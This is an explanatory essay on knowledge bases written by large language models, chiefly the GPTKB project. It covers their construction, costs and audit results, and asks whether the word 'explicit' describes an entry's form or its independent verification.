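# Explicit Format and Verified Content: Judging Whether a Knowledge Base Written by a Language Model Is Explicit

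## What a knowledge base is and how language models write one

A knowledge base is a stored collection of statements that a person or program can query and edit individually. Since the 1980s, people have built large ones by typing in statements, merging existing databases, or using software to extract statements from text. More recently, researchers have had large language models write them. A large language model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, is a program that learned to produce text from a very large body of writing. Any facts it learned are stored in billions of numerical weights, where nobody can read them directly. Writing a knowledge base from the model means extracting those facts as separate statements.

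The usual form of a statement is the triple: subject, relation, object. Three triples already make a small knowledge base:

```
(Munich, instanceOf, city)
(Munich, locatedIn, Germany)
(BMW, foundingLocation, Munich)
```

Munich, Germany and BMW are entities, *city* is a class, and the middle terms are relations. In *Knowledge Bases and Language Models*, Suchanek and Luu describe a knowledge base as a graph, with entities as nodes and relations as labelled arrows between them. Some knowledge bases also contain axioms, which are general rules such as "nobody has more than two parents". To get an answer, a user writes a query with blanks in it, often in a language called SPARQL. The pattern "?x foundingLocation ?y, ?y locatedIn Germany" matches every x whose founding place y lies in Germany. No single triple connects BMW with Germany, so the query engine joins two triples to return BMW. If the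 second triple were deleted, the query would no longer return BMW.

A language model doesn't give this kind of control over its facts. As Suchanek and Luu point out, if an aircraft manufacturer replaced its parts database with a model that gave each part a 99% probability of being on the plane, thousands of parts could still be missing, because a modern aircraft has millions. Nobody can list all the facts in a model. Correcting one takes retraining, an added external memory or a change to the weights, and each of these requires more resources and is less reliable than a one-line database update.

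The older ways of filling a knowledge base are slow. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down common sense, and by 2017 it held about 24.5 million axioms, most of them written by hand. By one estimate, Cyc cost 120 million dollars, or 2 to 6 dollars per axiom. Wikidata, which went online in 2012 under the Wikimedia Foundation, relies on volunteers and holds about 1.6 billion statements. It is only partly hand-built, since bots copied much of its data from other databases. But a Wikidata statement can include a reference to a supporting source, and an editor who finds an error can mark the statement as deprecated.

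### The GPTKB method

The main attempt to write a general knowledge base from a language model is GPTKB, a project at TU Dresden and partner universities. It uses elicitation, which means prompting a language model for the information it holds about a subject and storing the answers. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes the latest version, GPTKB 2.0, in enough detail to follow a single entry through the process.

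A run starts from one seed entity, here Vannevar Bush, the American engineer and science administrator. The choice hardly matters, because almost any subject is within a hop or two of New York or the Second World War, which lead to most other things. Giordano and Razniewski (2025), in *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization*, tested this with small crawls about ancient Babylon. Runs from ten different seeds, ranging from King Hammurabi to the minor goddess Tashmetum, produced 1,683 entities on average, compared with 1,670 for ten runs that all started from Hammurabi.

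In the next step, elicitation, GPT-5.1 receives the subject's name and a one-sentence description, with an instruction to return the facts it knows as triples. The suggested number is 25 to 50 or more for a very popular subject and perhaps 5 or 10 for a less popular one. The model should return an empty list if it does not know the subject. At least one triple has to name a class. The description helps keep facts about Steven Spielberg's 2005 film "Munich" out of the triples for the city. Hu and colleagues also tried two cheaper models on a sample of 100 entities. GPT-5.1 gave a median of 47 triples per entity, GPT-5-mini 33 and GPT-5-nano 8. The team chose GPT-5.1 for its breadth, even though GPT-5-nano's triples were slightly more often true.

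The pipeline classifies the object of each triple as an entity or a literal. Only entities, such as people, places and films, can become subjects of other triples; literals are values such as dates and numbers. The same string can be either, so GPT-5-mini classifies each object using the whole triple. For example, 01099 is a postcode in (Neustadt Dresden, postalCode, 01099) but a band in (Frisch, partOfBand, 01099). In the finished knowledge base, 22.6 million objects are literals and 15.8 million are entities.

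The next step is disambiguation, which means deciding whether two names denote the same thing, or one name several things. Suppose GPT-5.1 has produced (Mathieu Amalric, notableWork, Munich), and the base already contains Munich the city. The software retrieves the five existing entities with the most similar labels, and GPT-5-mini, given the triple, either picks one of them or answers "none of the above" or "unsure". Here the right answer is "none of the above", because the triple refers to the film *Munich*. GPT-5.1 then writes a one-sentence description of the new entity, using only the name and the triple. This description is then compared with those of existing entities that have exactly the same label. The second comparison helps when many entities share a label. More than 300 are called "Faculty of Law", for example, so the five candidates might not include the right one. If nothing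 matches, the film gets its own identifier, E854833, separate from the city's E21335. If something does match, the software links the mention to the existing entity and keeps any new spelling, such as "München", as an alias. In the team's manual checks, most of these decisions were right. Relations and classes go through a shorter version of the same procedure, which can merge *isLocatedIn* into *locatedIn*.

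The film is now added to the queue with its description and becomes the subject of a later elicitation. The whole process works by this recursion, with names from the models' answers used in the next prompts. No step compares a triple with any source outside the models. GPT-5.1 also writes the description that separates the film from the city, and every later decision about the entity relies on it, so a mistaken description could affect both what the pipeline merges and what it elicits next.

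The matching also makes the process slow, because names can't all be processed in parallel. If "Munich" and "Munich, Germany" are processed at the same time and neither is in the base yet, neither can be a candidate match for the other, and both are added as new entities. Hu and colleagues estimate that 38 million such decisions would take a year with an earlier method that matches as it goes. They instead hold back names that might have an unprocessed duplicate and run the rest in parallel. The run still took 70 days and 47.7 million calls to OpenAI's models.

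It produced 38.4 million triples about 1.6 million entities for 6,992 dollars in API fees, the charges for using the models over the internet, or about 5,500 triples per dollar. The comparison with Cyc overstates the model's advantage a little, because the fees leave out the researchers' time and the cost of training GPT-5.1, and because a Cyc axiom may state a general law where a triple states one fact. The crawl also did not run to completion. The team elicited facts about roughly a million entities, so some 600,000 others apparently occur only as objects in triples about other entities.

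Two earlier bases came out of the same project. *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 and treated names as identifiers, so everything named "Munich" is one entity. A clustering program merged relations and classes with similar labels only after the crawl, which cut the number of relations from 936,000 to 381,000.

| Base | Model | Triples | Entities | API cost | Running time |
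|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First GPTKB | GPT-4o-mini | 101M | 2.9M | $3,500 | 27 hours |
| GPTKB v1.5 | GPT-4.1 | 100M | 6.1M | $14,136 | 18 days |
| GPTKB 2.0 | GPT-5.1, with GPT-5-mini for sorting and matching | 38.4M | 1.6M | $6,992 | 70 days |

A large number of entries shows very little by itself about how much a model knows. *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), which introduced the method, treats the result as a lower bound, because a better prompt might bring out more. That seems right for the true and distinct entries, but a crawl can also produce near-duplicates and false entries. In the Babylon experiments of Giordano and Razniewski, GPT-4.1-mini ran out of new subjects and stopped in every English run, after about 12,000 triples. Prompted in Italian, German or French, it was still running after 96 hours, largely because it kept generating variants,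 such as the government of Elam and then the government of Elam during the Babylonian period. Llama 4 Scout, a model from Meta, had produced 2.5 million triples after 96 hours, most of them hallucinated.

### Elicited and extracted bases

A language model can also write a knowledge base from documents. *AutoSchemaKG* (Bai, Fan and colleagues, 2025) used a model to turn more than 50 million documents into ATLAS, a family of graphs with over 900 million nodes and 5.9 billion edges. ATLAS looks much like GPTKB, since both are large collections of linked statements. But ATLAS is an extracted base, meaning its content comes from documents given to the model, whereas an elicited base like GPTKB takes its content from the model's weights.

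A knowledge base elicited from a language model inherits the model's errors, biases and training cutoff. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) finds signs of the cutoff in GPTKB v1.5, which was elicited from GPT-4.1. OpenAI gives the model's cutoff as June 1, 2024, and the number of deaths recorded in the base drops steeply in the later months of 2024. The base also reflects the model's emphases. Its largest class is people, at 19%, whereas Wikidata's is scholarly articles, at 38%. Its ten most frequent relations include some that describe achievements, such as *notableWork* and *notableFor*. Almost 44% of the nationalities it records belong to English-speaking countries.

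Some entries contain traces of the training documents. Ghosh and colleagues found tens of thousands of image file names, which the model probably memorised from Wikipedia or Wikidata. They also found a spike in dates at 1753 and 1758, the years Linnaeus published the two books that founded the modern naming of plants and animals. None of these entries includes a reference to a source document. Hu and colleagues also list the lack of references as a limitation of GPTKB 2.0, and say that adding them afterwards is possible but hard at scale.

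An extracted knowledge base inherits the mistakes and gaps of its documents. If a newspaper misprints a birth date, a faithful extraction repeats the misprint. Extraction can also introduce errors by misreading the text. Finding the names in a sentence, working out which entity each one denotes and identifying the relation between them are separate tasks, and Suchanek and Luu warn that the errors add up. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Effective Knowledge Graph Constructors?*, call it unclear how well current models build graphs from documents without elaborate task-specific machinery, and they offer their own graphs as a foundation for experts to refine. The advantage of extraction is that readers can check an entry against its source passage, provided the builder kept the link between them.

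A model still influences the knowledge base when it works from documents. In AutoSchemaKG, the model also devised the schema, the categories into which the statements fall. Bai and colleagues report that this schema agrees 95% in meaning with schemas that people wrote, but the model still chose the categories. "Extracted" describes where the claims come from and does not mean that the model added nothing.

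### What an entry has to match

Whether an entry is correct depends on its reference standard, which is what the entry is supposed to match. That standard can be the world, the model's own beliefs, or the values of some group of people.

Most users judge an entry by whether it is true of the world. For example, GPTKB 2.0 contains the triple (Calusa Beach, locatedIn, Monroe County, Florida), which is correct because the beach is in the Florida Keys and the Keys are in Monroe County. It would still be correct if GPT-5.1 gave a different answer when asked again.

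The second standard for judging an entry is what the model states. GPTKB v1.5 contains the triple (Ohio's 7th congressional district, currentRepresentative, William McKinley). McKinley, the US president, died in 1901, and Ghosh and colleagues count the triple as an error. But it accurately records what GPT-4.1 stated, so someone auditing the model would want to keep it. Different models can also be wrong about the same fact. Hu and colleagues compared a GPT model's output about the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever with a Llama model's, and each gave a birth date that disagrees with Wikipedia's. A record of what the models state should include both dates, even though they would be errors in a biography.

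The third standard is values: an entry is correct if it matches the values of the people the base is meant to represent. For example, the invented entry (reading a friend's diary without asking, isJudged, wrong) is correct if those people judge the act to be wrong, so it could be correct for one community and incorrect for another. Some machine-written bases of common sense and social norms contain entries like this.

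So an edit can make an entry better by one standard and worse by another. If a volunteer replaced McKinley with the district's actual representative, the triple would become true but would no longer be evidence about GPT-4.1. Some entries fail by both standards. For example, the audit found (Connections (TV series), hasMethod, tt0078588), where the object is the programme's number in the film database IMDb. Ghosh and colleagues attribute such odd relations to the clustering step, which probably replaced a sensible relation with an unrelated one. If so, the entry is neither true nor something the model produced.

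The GPTKB researchers mainly aim to meet the second standard. They call such a base an epistemic twin, meaning a symbolic, human-readable approximation of what a language model holds to be true. *Epistemic Twins* (2026) argues that a twin would let a researcher browse first and form hypotheses later. Benchmarks, by contrast, test a model on questions that somebody thought of in advance, and mechanistic interpretability, which traces outputs back to particular weights, also needs a hypothesis about where to look. Asking the model directly is a poor substitute for browsing. When Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT how many individual people it knew, it replied that it did not "know" any, although the base elicited from GPT-4.1 has about 1.2 million.

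However, an entry may not reflect a stable belief. Giordano and Razniewski repeated their Babylon crawl ten times with the same model, prompt and seed, and with the randomness setting at zero. Any two runs shared only about a third of the entity names they produced between them. Many of the differences were in wording, and average agreement rose to 58% when near-identical names counted as matches. Popular entities recurred more reliably than obscure ones. A single crawl is therefore a sample of what the model will state, and one appearance of an obscure triple is weak evidence that the model holds it as a stable belief.

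Counts over a whole knowledge base can differ considerably between closely related bases, even though they look more stable. GPTKB v1.5 records 1.16 women for every man, while a similar query on GPTKB 2.0 returns 70,000 men and 34,000 women. The model, the prompts and the treatment of names all changed between the two versions, and nobody has separated their effects. Anyone who cites such a ratio as a fact about "what GPT believes" should say which base it came from.

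### Five properties that usually go together

*Knowledge Base Construction from Language Models*, the web page of a research programme in this area, calls a language model a "compressed, implicit knowledge base". By that way of speaking, GPTKB makes implicit knowledge explicit. In a base like Cyc the word "explicit" covered several properties at once, and there was seldom a reason to pull them apart:

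- Declarative syntax: entries are well-formed statements that a program can parse and a person can read.
- Compositional semantics: the meanings of an entry's parts, and the way they combine, fix the meaning of the entry.
- Separate storage: entries sit outside the model's weights, and an editor can change them without retraining.
- Human authorship: a person composed the entry. Approving an entry that a machine composed is a different act.
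- Independent justification: there are grounds for accepting the entry that do not come from the model that produced it.

Separate storage also raises the question of causal use, meaning whether the stored entries cause the system's behaviour, so that changing an entry changes the behaviour. The following sections first discuss which of these properties the word "explicit" properly names, and then test each property in turn.

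## Whether "explicit" describes the form of knowledge or the grounds for it

The GPTKB triple that lists William McKinley as the current representative of Ohio's 7th district has the form of explicit knowledge. A program can parse it, its meaning follows from its parts, and an editor could delete it without retraining a model. It is also false, and nobody had independent grounds for it. Whether it counts as explicit depends on whether "explicit" describes the form of an entry or the reasons for accepting it, and philosophers and computer scientists have used the word in both senses.

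### How much work the reader has to do

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1990) argues in *When is Information Explicitly Represented?* that explicitness depends on how much computation a given reader needs to extract the information. The numeral "5" gives the number five more explicitly than "the fifth root of 3125", because the reader has to work out the root. "The seventeenth root of 762,939,453,125" is also 5, but is even less explicit. A reader who had memorised the powers of 5, however, could recall the answer. Explicitness therefore comes in degrees, and the same string can be more explicit for one reader than for another.

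A knowledge base can be highly explicit for software and barely explicit for the person who has to oversee it. A query engine handles E854833, GPTKB 2.0's identifier for the film *Munich*, as easily as any other string, while a person has to look up the label first. The engine can join two triples to derive that BMW's founding place is in Germany, but a person scrolling through 38.4 million triples might never find either of them. Even a short entry can be hard for a person to use. *Explicitness* (tsvibt, 2023), an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes someone who can define every term in a mathematical formula and still can't do much with it.

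Kirsh reached this measure by asking what makes written words seem so explicit. Steiner (2005), in *Mental Explicitness*, lists the four properties he found: a written word has a definite location, it keeps its meaning when moved, its meaning is determinate, and anyone who knows the language grasps that meaning directly. Kirsh doubted that mental representations share all four, and he gave priority to the last, direct access to meaning.

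Kirsh also held that information is fully explicit only if the reader can get at it in constant time, meaning in a number of steps that does not grow with the size of what there is to read. The computer scientist Robert Hadley objected in 1995 that this test is far too strict because it excludes virtually every sentence of natural language. Longer sentences generally take longer to parse, yet a plain English sentence is most people's idea of an explicit statement. Hadley also denied that the ordinary use of "explicit" was as confused as Kirsh claimed, and he offered definitions that keep the clear cases. Kirsh does have a point, though, because some grammatical sentences are hard to understand. Almost nobody grasps "Police police police police police" (police whom other police oversee also oversee police) on first reading.

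Hadley seems right about the cutoff and Kirsh about the underlying measure, but one need not accept both. Monge Martínez (1998), in *Explicitness with psychological ground*, proposed an intermediate view that keeps a requirement on structure and treats explicitness as a continuous scale. The dispute matters less for triples than for English, since a triple always has three parts and most are short. A long axiom with nested conditions, which Cyc allows, would be harder to count as explicit under the strict test.

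A more serious disagreement is about whether easy access is enough to make information explicit. Steiner attributes to the philosopher Jerry Fodor the view that information is explicit when a distinct physical symbol encodes it through its syntax. Andy Clark and Hugh Clapin instead require only that the system can use the information easily and in many ways, so facts spread across a neural network's weights can be explicit. GPT-4.1 can state at once that Munich is in Germany, and can use the fact to plan a trip or correct an essay. If easy access is enough, the fact was explicit before anyone built GPTKB, and elicitation only copied it.

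Steiner rejects the pure access view because it confuses how a system stores something with what the system can do, and because it doesn't distinguish information the system could use from information it is using now. His own definition requires a distinct structure whose function is to carry the content, though the structure needn't have sharp physical boundaries. He reads Kirsh as requiring both a distinct structure and quick access. The requirement of a distinct structure is worth keeping when judging a knowledge base. Because the McKinley triple is a separate item, an editor can find and remove it without changing the rest, and this is most of the base's advantage over the model.

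### Information that no entry states

A system can also carry information that none of its symbols expresses. In 1982, the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished "explicit", "implicit" and "tacit" information. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) quotes his definition of "explicit". Information is explicit in a system if the right place in the system contains a physically structured object, such as a formula or string, and there is an interpretation for the object and a mechanism that reads it.

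Implicit information is whatever the explicit information logically implies. Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of a system that stores "Eeyore is a donkey" and "All donkeys have ears", and so implicitly represents that Eeyore has ears. Tacit information is built into the workings of the system. Dennett's example is a pocket calculator, which gives 4 for 2 + 2 without looking up any rule of arithmetic, because its engineers designed the circuits to conform to the rules. A calculator that used a stored table of sums would represent the same facts explicitly. Tacit information is the loosest of Dennett's three categories, and Chandler points out that Dennett conceded he had given "tacit" only "an impressionistic, ostensive definition", meaning that he had defined it by pointing to examples.

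Explicit, implicit and tacit knowledge all occur around a knowledge base. The triple (BMW, foundingLocation, Munich) is explicit. The fact that BMW was founded in Germany is implicit, because it follows from the triple about Munich and an obvious rule about places. The query engine's ability to join triples is tacit, at least relative to the base, because no triple describes how to do it.

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, looks more closely at where unstated information can be. He starts from a remark that Dennett heard from a chess programmer about a rival's program: "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful for beating the program, although no symbol in the program meant anything like that. Such information can be in the order in which a program does things. If a fault-finding program checks the capacitors only after the power supply has passed its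 test, then once it reaches the capacitors it carries the information that the power supply works, even if its memory doesn't record this. Information can also depend on the surroundings. Directions such as "two lefts, a right, opposite the blue Chevy station wagon" fix where a house is without stating its location, and they can lead a visitor to the bus depot if the car has moved. Finally, a program can execute a rule without representing it, just as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching.

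GPTKB 2.0 has information of the first kind. Its separate identifiers for Munich the film and Munich the city indicate that these are different things, whether or not any triple states this. When the matching step wrongly creates a second identifier for one thing, the identifiers falsely indicate two things. A reader who checks triples one at a time could find them all true and miss this error.

Cummins deliberately allows information to be false, but he requires more of knowledge and belief. The system must contain a representation of the content, it must be able to reason from that representation, and the representation must be open to testing against evidence. The McKinley triple meets the first condition, and it would meet the second if some program reasoned from the base. Brian Cantwell Smith's hypothesis about knowledge representation requires that a system actually use its stored entries,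 which has to be tested separately. The third condition is harder because the GPTKB pipeline has no outside check, so any testing has to come from someone else, such as an auditor. But a belief can be open to testing before anyone has tested it, and it can still be a belief after it fails. Cummins's condition therefore involves evidence without requiring that the evidence be good.

Logicians make a similar distinction between explicit and implicit belief. Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, complained that nobody had adequately characterised the kind of belief behind terms such as "knowledge base". Jaakko Hintikka's standard model was well known to be flawed because it made every agent believe all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Anyone who accepted the axioms of arithmetic would also believe every theorem that follows from them. Levesque instead used one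 operator for explicit belief, which is what an agent actively holds true, and another for implicit belief, which is whatever follows from it. An agent that explicitly believes *p* and *if p then q* implicitly believes *q*, but it may never have put the two together.

Lorini and Romero's *Decision Procedures for Epistemic Logic Exploiting Belief Bases* defines the distinction in a way that fits a stored collection more directly. An agent's explicit beliefs are the facts in its belief base, and its implicit beliefs are the facts it could deduce from them. This distinction does not depend on whether the entries are correct. If an agent's belief base contained the McKinley triple and the rule that current representatives are alive, the agent would implicitly believe that McKinley is alive, by the same kind of deduction it would apply to true entries.

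### Tying the word to reasons

The philosopher Robert Brandom uses "explicit" differently in *Making It Explicit* (1994). For him, making something explicit means putting it in a form where it can serve as a reason for other claims and where people can ask for reasons for it. He contrasts a person who calls something red with a parrot that has learned to squawk "red" at red things. The parrot may be as reliable as the person, but it doesn't treat red as ruling out green, and it can't say how it knows. A person who claims that something is red commits herself to what follows from the claim, and others can hold her to it.

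Brandom separates being committed to a claim from being entitled to it. A historian who asserted that McKinley represents Ohio's 7th district today would be committed to the claim that McKinley is alive. If a colleague objected that McKinley died in 1901, the historian would have to defend her assertion or withdraw it. So even in Brandom's sense, a claim can be explicit when it is false and the speaker isn't entitled to it, as long as she is answerable for it.

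This requirement causes trouble for the GPTKB entry. The entry has consequences and conflicts with other facts, so its content can be used in an argument, but it's unclear who has asserted it. The researchers publish the base as a picture of what a model states, and they don't vouch for each of its 100 million triples. GPT-4.1 can produce a defence if asked, but philosophers would probably disagree about whether that makes it answerable for the claim. The entry is perhaps best described as a well-formed claim that nobody has undertaken to defend.

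Sergei Artemov's justification logic builds the reasons into the notation. Older logics of knowledge write □F for "the agent knows F" and leave out how the agent knows it. Artemov, whose paper *The Logic of Justification* appeared in 2008, writes t:F, which means "t is a justification for F". Take F to be "Calusa Beach is in Monroe County" and let t be a county map. Let G be "Calusa Beach is in Florida", and let s be a gazetteer which shows that if F holds, then so does G. The logic has a rule for combining the two:

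```
s:(F → G)  →  ( t:F  →  (s·t):G )
```

If s justifies the step from F to G and t justifies F, then s and t together justify G. The term s·t records what the conclusion depends on, so if the map turns out to be unreliable, anyone can see that the conclusion about Florida has lost part of its support. A bare triple contains only F, with no place for t, whereas a Wikidata statement with a reference is much closer to t:F.

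However, the notation doesn't make the evidence good. If g stands for "GPT-4.1 stated it" and M for the McKinley triple, then g:M is a well-formed expression. Some versions of the logic add the principle t:F → F, under which only true statements can have justifications, and they would rule out g:M because M is false. Versions without that principle let someone record bad evidence alongside good. In both, a reader can see from the term what the claim rests on, but users of the logic must decide for themselves whether a model's word or a citation should count as evidence.

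Brandom and Artemov make a good case for displaying reasons, but give little support for treating "explicit" as a synonym for "verified". A false sentence can be as clear as a true one. "Munich is in Austria" takes no more computation to understand than "Munich is in Germany", and a query engine returns either just as quickly. tsvibt notes that the more explicit something is in a mind, the more honestly one can report it, and that one can also lie about it. Knowledge can therefore be explicit in form without being verified.

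### What the word "knowledge" adds

"Explicit knowledge" is a stronger phrase than "explicit statement", because on most accounts nobody can know something false. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) took five definitions from philosophy, worked out what each would mean for a language model, and asked 105 people whether they agreed with the definitions. About half were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists.

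| Someone knows *p* if | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| *p* is true and they believe it | 49% disagree | 52% agree |
| *p* is true, they believe it, and they have a justification | 47% agree, 34% disagree | 57% agree |
| *p* is in their store of knowledge, with no further analysis | 84% disagree | 57% disagree |
| *p* is true, and they believe it through intellectual virtue, which aims at truth | 62% agree | 57% agree |
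| they believe *p*, and the belief leads to correct predictions | 60% disagree | 31% agree, 36% disagree |

The third definition is the interesting one for a knowledge base because it is close to what people rely on when they call every entry knowledge just for being in the base. Fierro and colleagues derived it from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, who argues that knowledge can't be broken down into simpler parts such as belief and justification. For a language model, they turned this into a test of whether *p* is in the model's "knowledge bank". The test is weaker than Williamson's theory, which holds that nobody can know a falsehood. This definition was the least popular in both groups.

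The survey included only about 38 computer scientists, so a single answer moves a percentage by more than two points. Fierro and colleagues also suspect that the word "useful" in the question about predictions put some people off. But the rejection of the storage definition is too large to attribute to a few respondents, and the two definitions with the broadest support both require more than a true belief.

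The full form of the first definition is stricter than the version in the survey. It also requires the system to believe whatever follows from *p*, and to believe nothing that implies *p* is false. Fierro and colleagues illustrate the difference with Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta. The model answered that platypuses are mammals. It also answered that mammals don't lay eggs and that platypuses do, which together imply that platypuses are not mammals. So by the first definition, it doesn't know that platypuses are mammals. When asked to explain its answer, though, the model gave correct steps, including that platypuses lack some of the usual features of mammals. Fierro and colleagues count this as knowledge by the second definition. The model also passes the prediction test, because "mammals don't lay eggs" is right most of the time.

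If someone elicited that answer as (platypus, instanceOf, mammal), the triple would look the same whichever definition was correct. The entry would show neither the contradiction with the other answers nor the explanation. The explanation also came from the model, so it could satisfy the second definition without being independent justification.

Respondents also disagreed about whether language models know anything. Among philosophers, 54% said that current models do not and 11% said that they do. Computer scientists split almost evenly, with 31% answering no and 34% yes. When asked whether language models could know things in theory, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists said yes. The figures for "current" models are dated because they refer to the models of 2024. They still show that calling a model's output knowledge, unlike calling a triple well-formed, means taking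 a side in an open dispute.

### Format against verification

Form and grounds can vary separately, so there are four combinations, each with a real example. Here, "verified" means checked successfully against something other than the system that holds the content.

| | Verified | Not verified |
|---|---|---|
| **Explicit** | Wikidata's statement that Berlin is the capital of Germany | GPTKB v1.5's triple about William McKinley |
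| **Not explicit** | The arithmetic built into a pocket calculator | The chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early |

Anyone can check the statement about Berlin against the German constitution, which names the city as the capital. The McKinley triple is just as easy to parse, but it failed the first time an outside auditor checked it. Most GPTKB triples are in the same cell as the McKinley triple only because nobody has checked them. Some are true and will move to the left once someone checks them.

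The calculator has no stored entry for 2 + 2, but engineers designed its circuits around the rules of arithmetic, and a user can check its answers against sums done on paper. The chess program's queen policy is not written down anywhere either, and nobody had shown that it was good chess. The programmer said an opponent could usually count on chasing the queen around the board.

Some systems check that their entries are consistent without verifying that they are true. Fierro and colleagues describe one attempt to make a model's answers more consistent, a "belief bank" that separately stores what the model has already stated. A program looks for the set of beliefs that best satisfies a list of weighted logical constraints, and the system uses the result to prompt the model. This can catch a contradiction like the one about platypuses. But false statements can be consistent with each other,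 so the entries belong in the same cell as the McKinley triple until somebody checks them against the facts.

Verification also differs from form in that it depends on the reference standard. A log of GPT-4.1's answers would be direct evidence for the McKinley triple as a record of what the model stated, but not as a claim about Ohio. The same string can therefore belong in the right-hand column for a political scientist and in the left-hand column for someone auditing the model. If "explicit" also required verification, these two readers would disagree about whether the entry is explicit, even though they agree about its form.

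Using one word for both also hides which repair a system needs. Cleaner syntax won't make the McKinley triple true, and the calculator will still have no entry that an editor could change, however much it is tested. Producing explicit statements and checking them are also separate costs, and the API fees for GPTKB 2.0 cover only the first. Someone who hears that the project produced millions of pieces of "explicit knowledge" could easily think the fees covered both.

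## Testing whether entries have a definite form and meaning

The McKinley triple is false, but a reader can tell what would have to be the case for it to be true. Some entries don't get that far. GPTKB v1.5's triple (Connections (TV series), hasMethod, tt0078588) parses like any other, yet it's hard to say what it would mean for an IMDb number to be a television series' method. Four tests help an auditor find entries like this:

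- Parsing: a program can split every entry into its parts.
- Naming: each name denotes one thing.
- Relations: a relation means the same in every entry that uses it.
- Inference: whatever follows from a relation's meaning also holds.

### Parsing and the English in the labels

GPTKB 2.0 passes the parsing test by design. Hu and colleagues prompt GPT-5.1 to return a list of records with the keys "subject", "predicate" and "object", then store each triple in six fields: an identifier and a label for each of the three parts. A literal has a label but no identifier. An answer in any other form can't become an entry, while a meaningless triple such as (Tuesday, locatedIn, the square root of 9) would pass, so a pass rate of 100% shows little more than that the software works.

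Parsing is a harder test when it includes the values inside an entry. More than half of the objects in GPTKB 2.0 are literals, and a program that sorts towns by distance has to split a string such as "75km" into a number and a unit. Dates need similar work. Ghosh and colleagues used pattern matching to standardize the objects of relations in GPTKB v1.5 with "year" or "date" in their names, putting "00" wherever a day or month was missing, and got 2.7 million usable dates. The prompt used to classify objects in GPTKB 2.0 also includes "verbose phrases" among literals, so some objects may be English text that a query engine can't parse.

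The AI researcher Drew McDermott gave the classic warning about well-formed symbols in a 1976 paper, "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity". One of the mistakes he ridiculed was the "wishful mnemonic". Ireson-Paine, in a review also titled *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, explains this as a name for what a programmer would like a program to do rather than what it does. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell revived the complaint in a talk summarised in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021). If people describe a program that extracts information from texts as "reading" them, they may come to believe it does much the same thing as a human reader.

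McDermott's example was a diagram in which an arrow labelled IS-A linked HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. The HAPPINESS node was empty, and English-speaking readers supplied its meaning. As quoted in *Truly Part of You*, an essay on the website Read the Sequences, his remedy was for the programmer to replace key names with gensyms, arbitrary symbols generated by a program, and "see if he still admires his system". If STATE-OF-MIND becomes G1073, the entry reads IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), "which looks much more dubious". The essay then renames every symbol, giving G1071(G1072, G1073), and no reader could tell that this entry was about happiness.

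GPTKB 2.0 already works partly like this, because it uses identifiers such as E854833. If someone deleted every English label, a query written with identifiers would return the same results, but a person would not know what those results referred to.

But the renaming might remove less meaning from a large base than from McDermott's diagram. Wilks, in *The "Fodor"-FODOR fallacy bites back*, is just as scornful of explaining a word by a symbol that is the same word in different type, but he argues that meaning comes from how whole structures relate to each other and to the world. In a renamed GPTKB, the dates and numbers would still be legible, and an analyst could compare the pattern of links with a base that still had its labels, such as Wikidata. A node with thousands of links and the number 1158 attached might turn out to be Munich, which was officially founded in that year. So the essay's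 claim that deleted names "don't grow back" is right for a single triple but probably too strong for 15.8 million links.

That kind of reconstruction works only if each identifier stands for the same thing throughout. McDermott (1978), in *Tarskian Semantics, or No Notation Without Denotation!*, describes a method that sets a suitable standard. It first assigns each basic symbol an object, a function or a predicate, then gives rules for working out the meanings of longer expressions. For (Munich, locatedIn, Germany), it would assign a city to *Munich*, a country to *Germany*, and to *locatedIn* the relation between a thing and a place that contains it. The triple is true if the city has that relation to the country. If any of the three symbols stands for two things, the rule gives no definite answer.

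### Whether each name denotes one thing

Hu and colleagues tested naming in GPTKB 2.0 by checking four samples of 100 cases by hand. In the first sample, the software had linked each mention to an existing entity with the same label, and 98 of the links were correct. In one error, the software had merged Eleonora Gonzaga, the mother of a 16th-century duke of Urbino, with an empress of the same name who lived a century later. In the second sample, the labels differed, and 91 of the links were correct, which brings the average for the two samples to 94.5%. One error in this sample merged GSettings, an interface through which Linux programs save their preferences, with dconf, the storage system behind it.

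The other two samples tested whether the software had kept entities apart correctly. All 100 pairs with the same label and different identifiers were different things. "Brother Jack", for example, is both a jazz album and a character in Ralph Ellison's novel *Invisible Man*. To look for duplicates under different labels, the team compared each of 100 entities with the 20 whose labels were most similar, and found no duplicate for 95 of them. A square in Mexico City was one of the failures, because the base had it both as "Etiopía / Plaza de la Transparencia" and as "Plaza Etiopía". The average for splits is 97.5%. The same checks on relations and classes gave lower figures:

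| | Merges correct | Splits correct |
|---|---|---|
| Entities | 94.5% | 97.5% |
| Relations | 89% | 91% |
| Classes | 87% | 94% |

These are good results for a pipeline with no outside list of entities to match against. But the entity averages give equal weight to easy and hard cases, and the software is wrong about one time in eleven when it merges two different labels. With 100 cases, 91 correct is compatible with a true rate from about 84% to 95%. The search for duplicates would also miss any whose labels look very different, as the team acknowledges.

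An auditor looking for bad merges can start with the entities that have the most names. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026), which presents the web interface to the base, includes a query that lists them. The United States comes first with 128 names, which seems plausible for a country. The Academy Award for Best Cinematography comes second with 109, which is a lot for one award. Clicking on a name shows the prompt and the candidates behind the merge, so the auditor can check whether all 109 belong.

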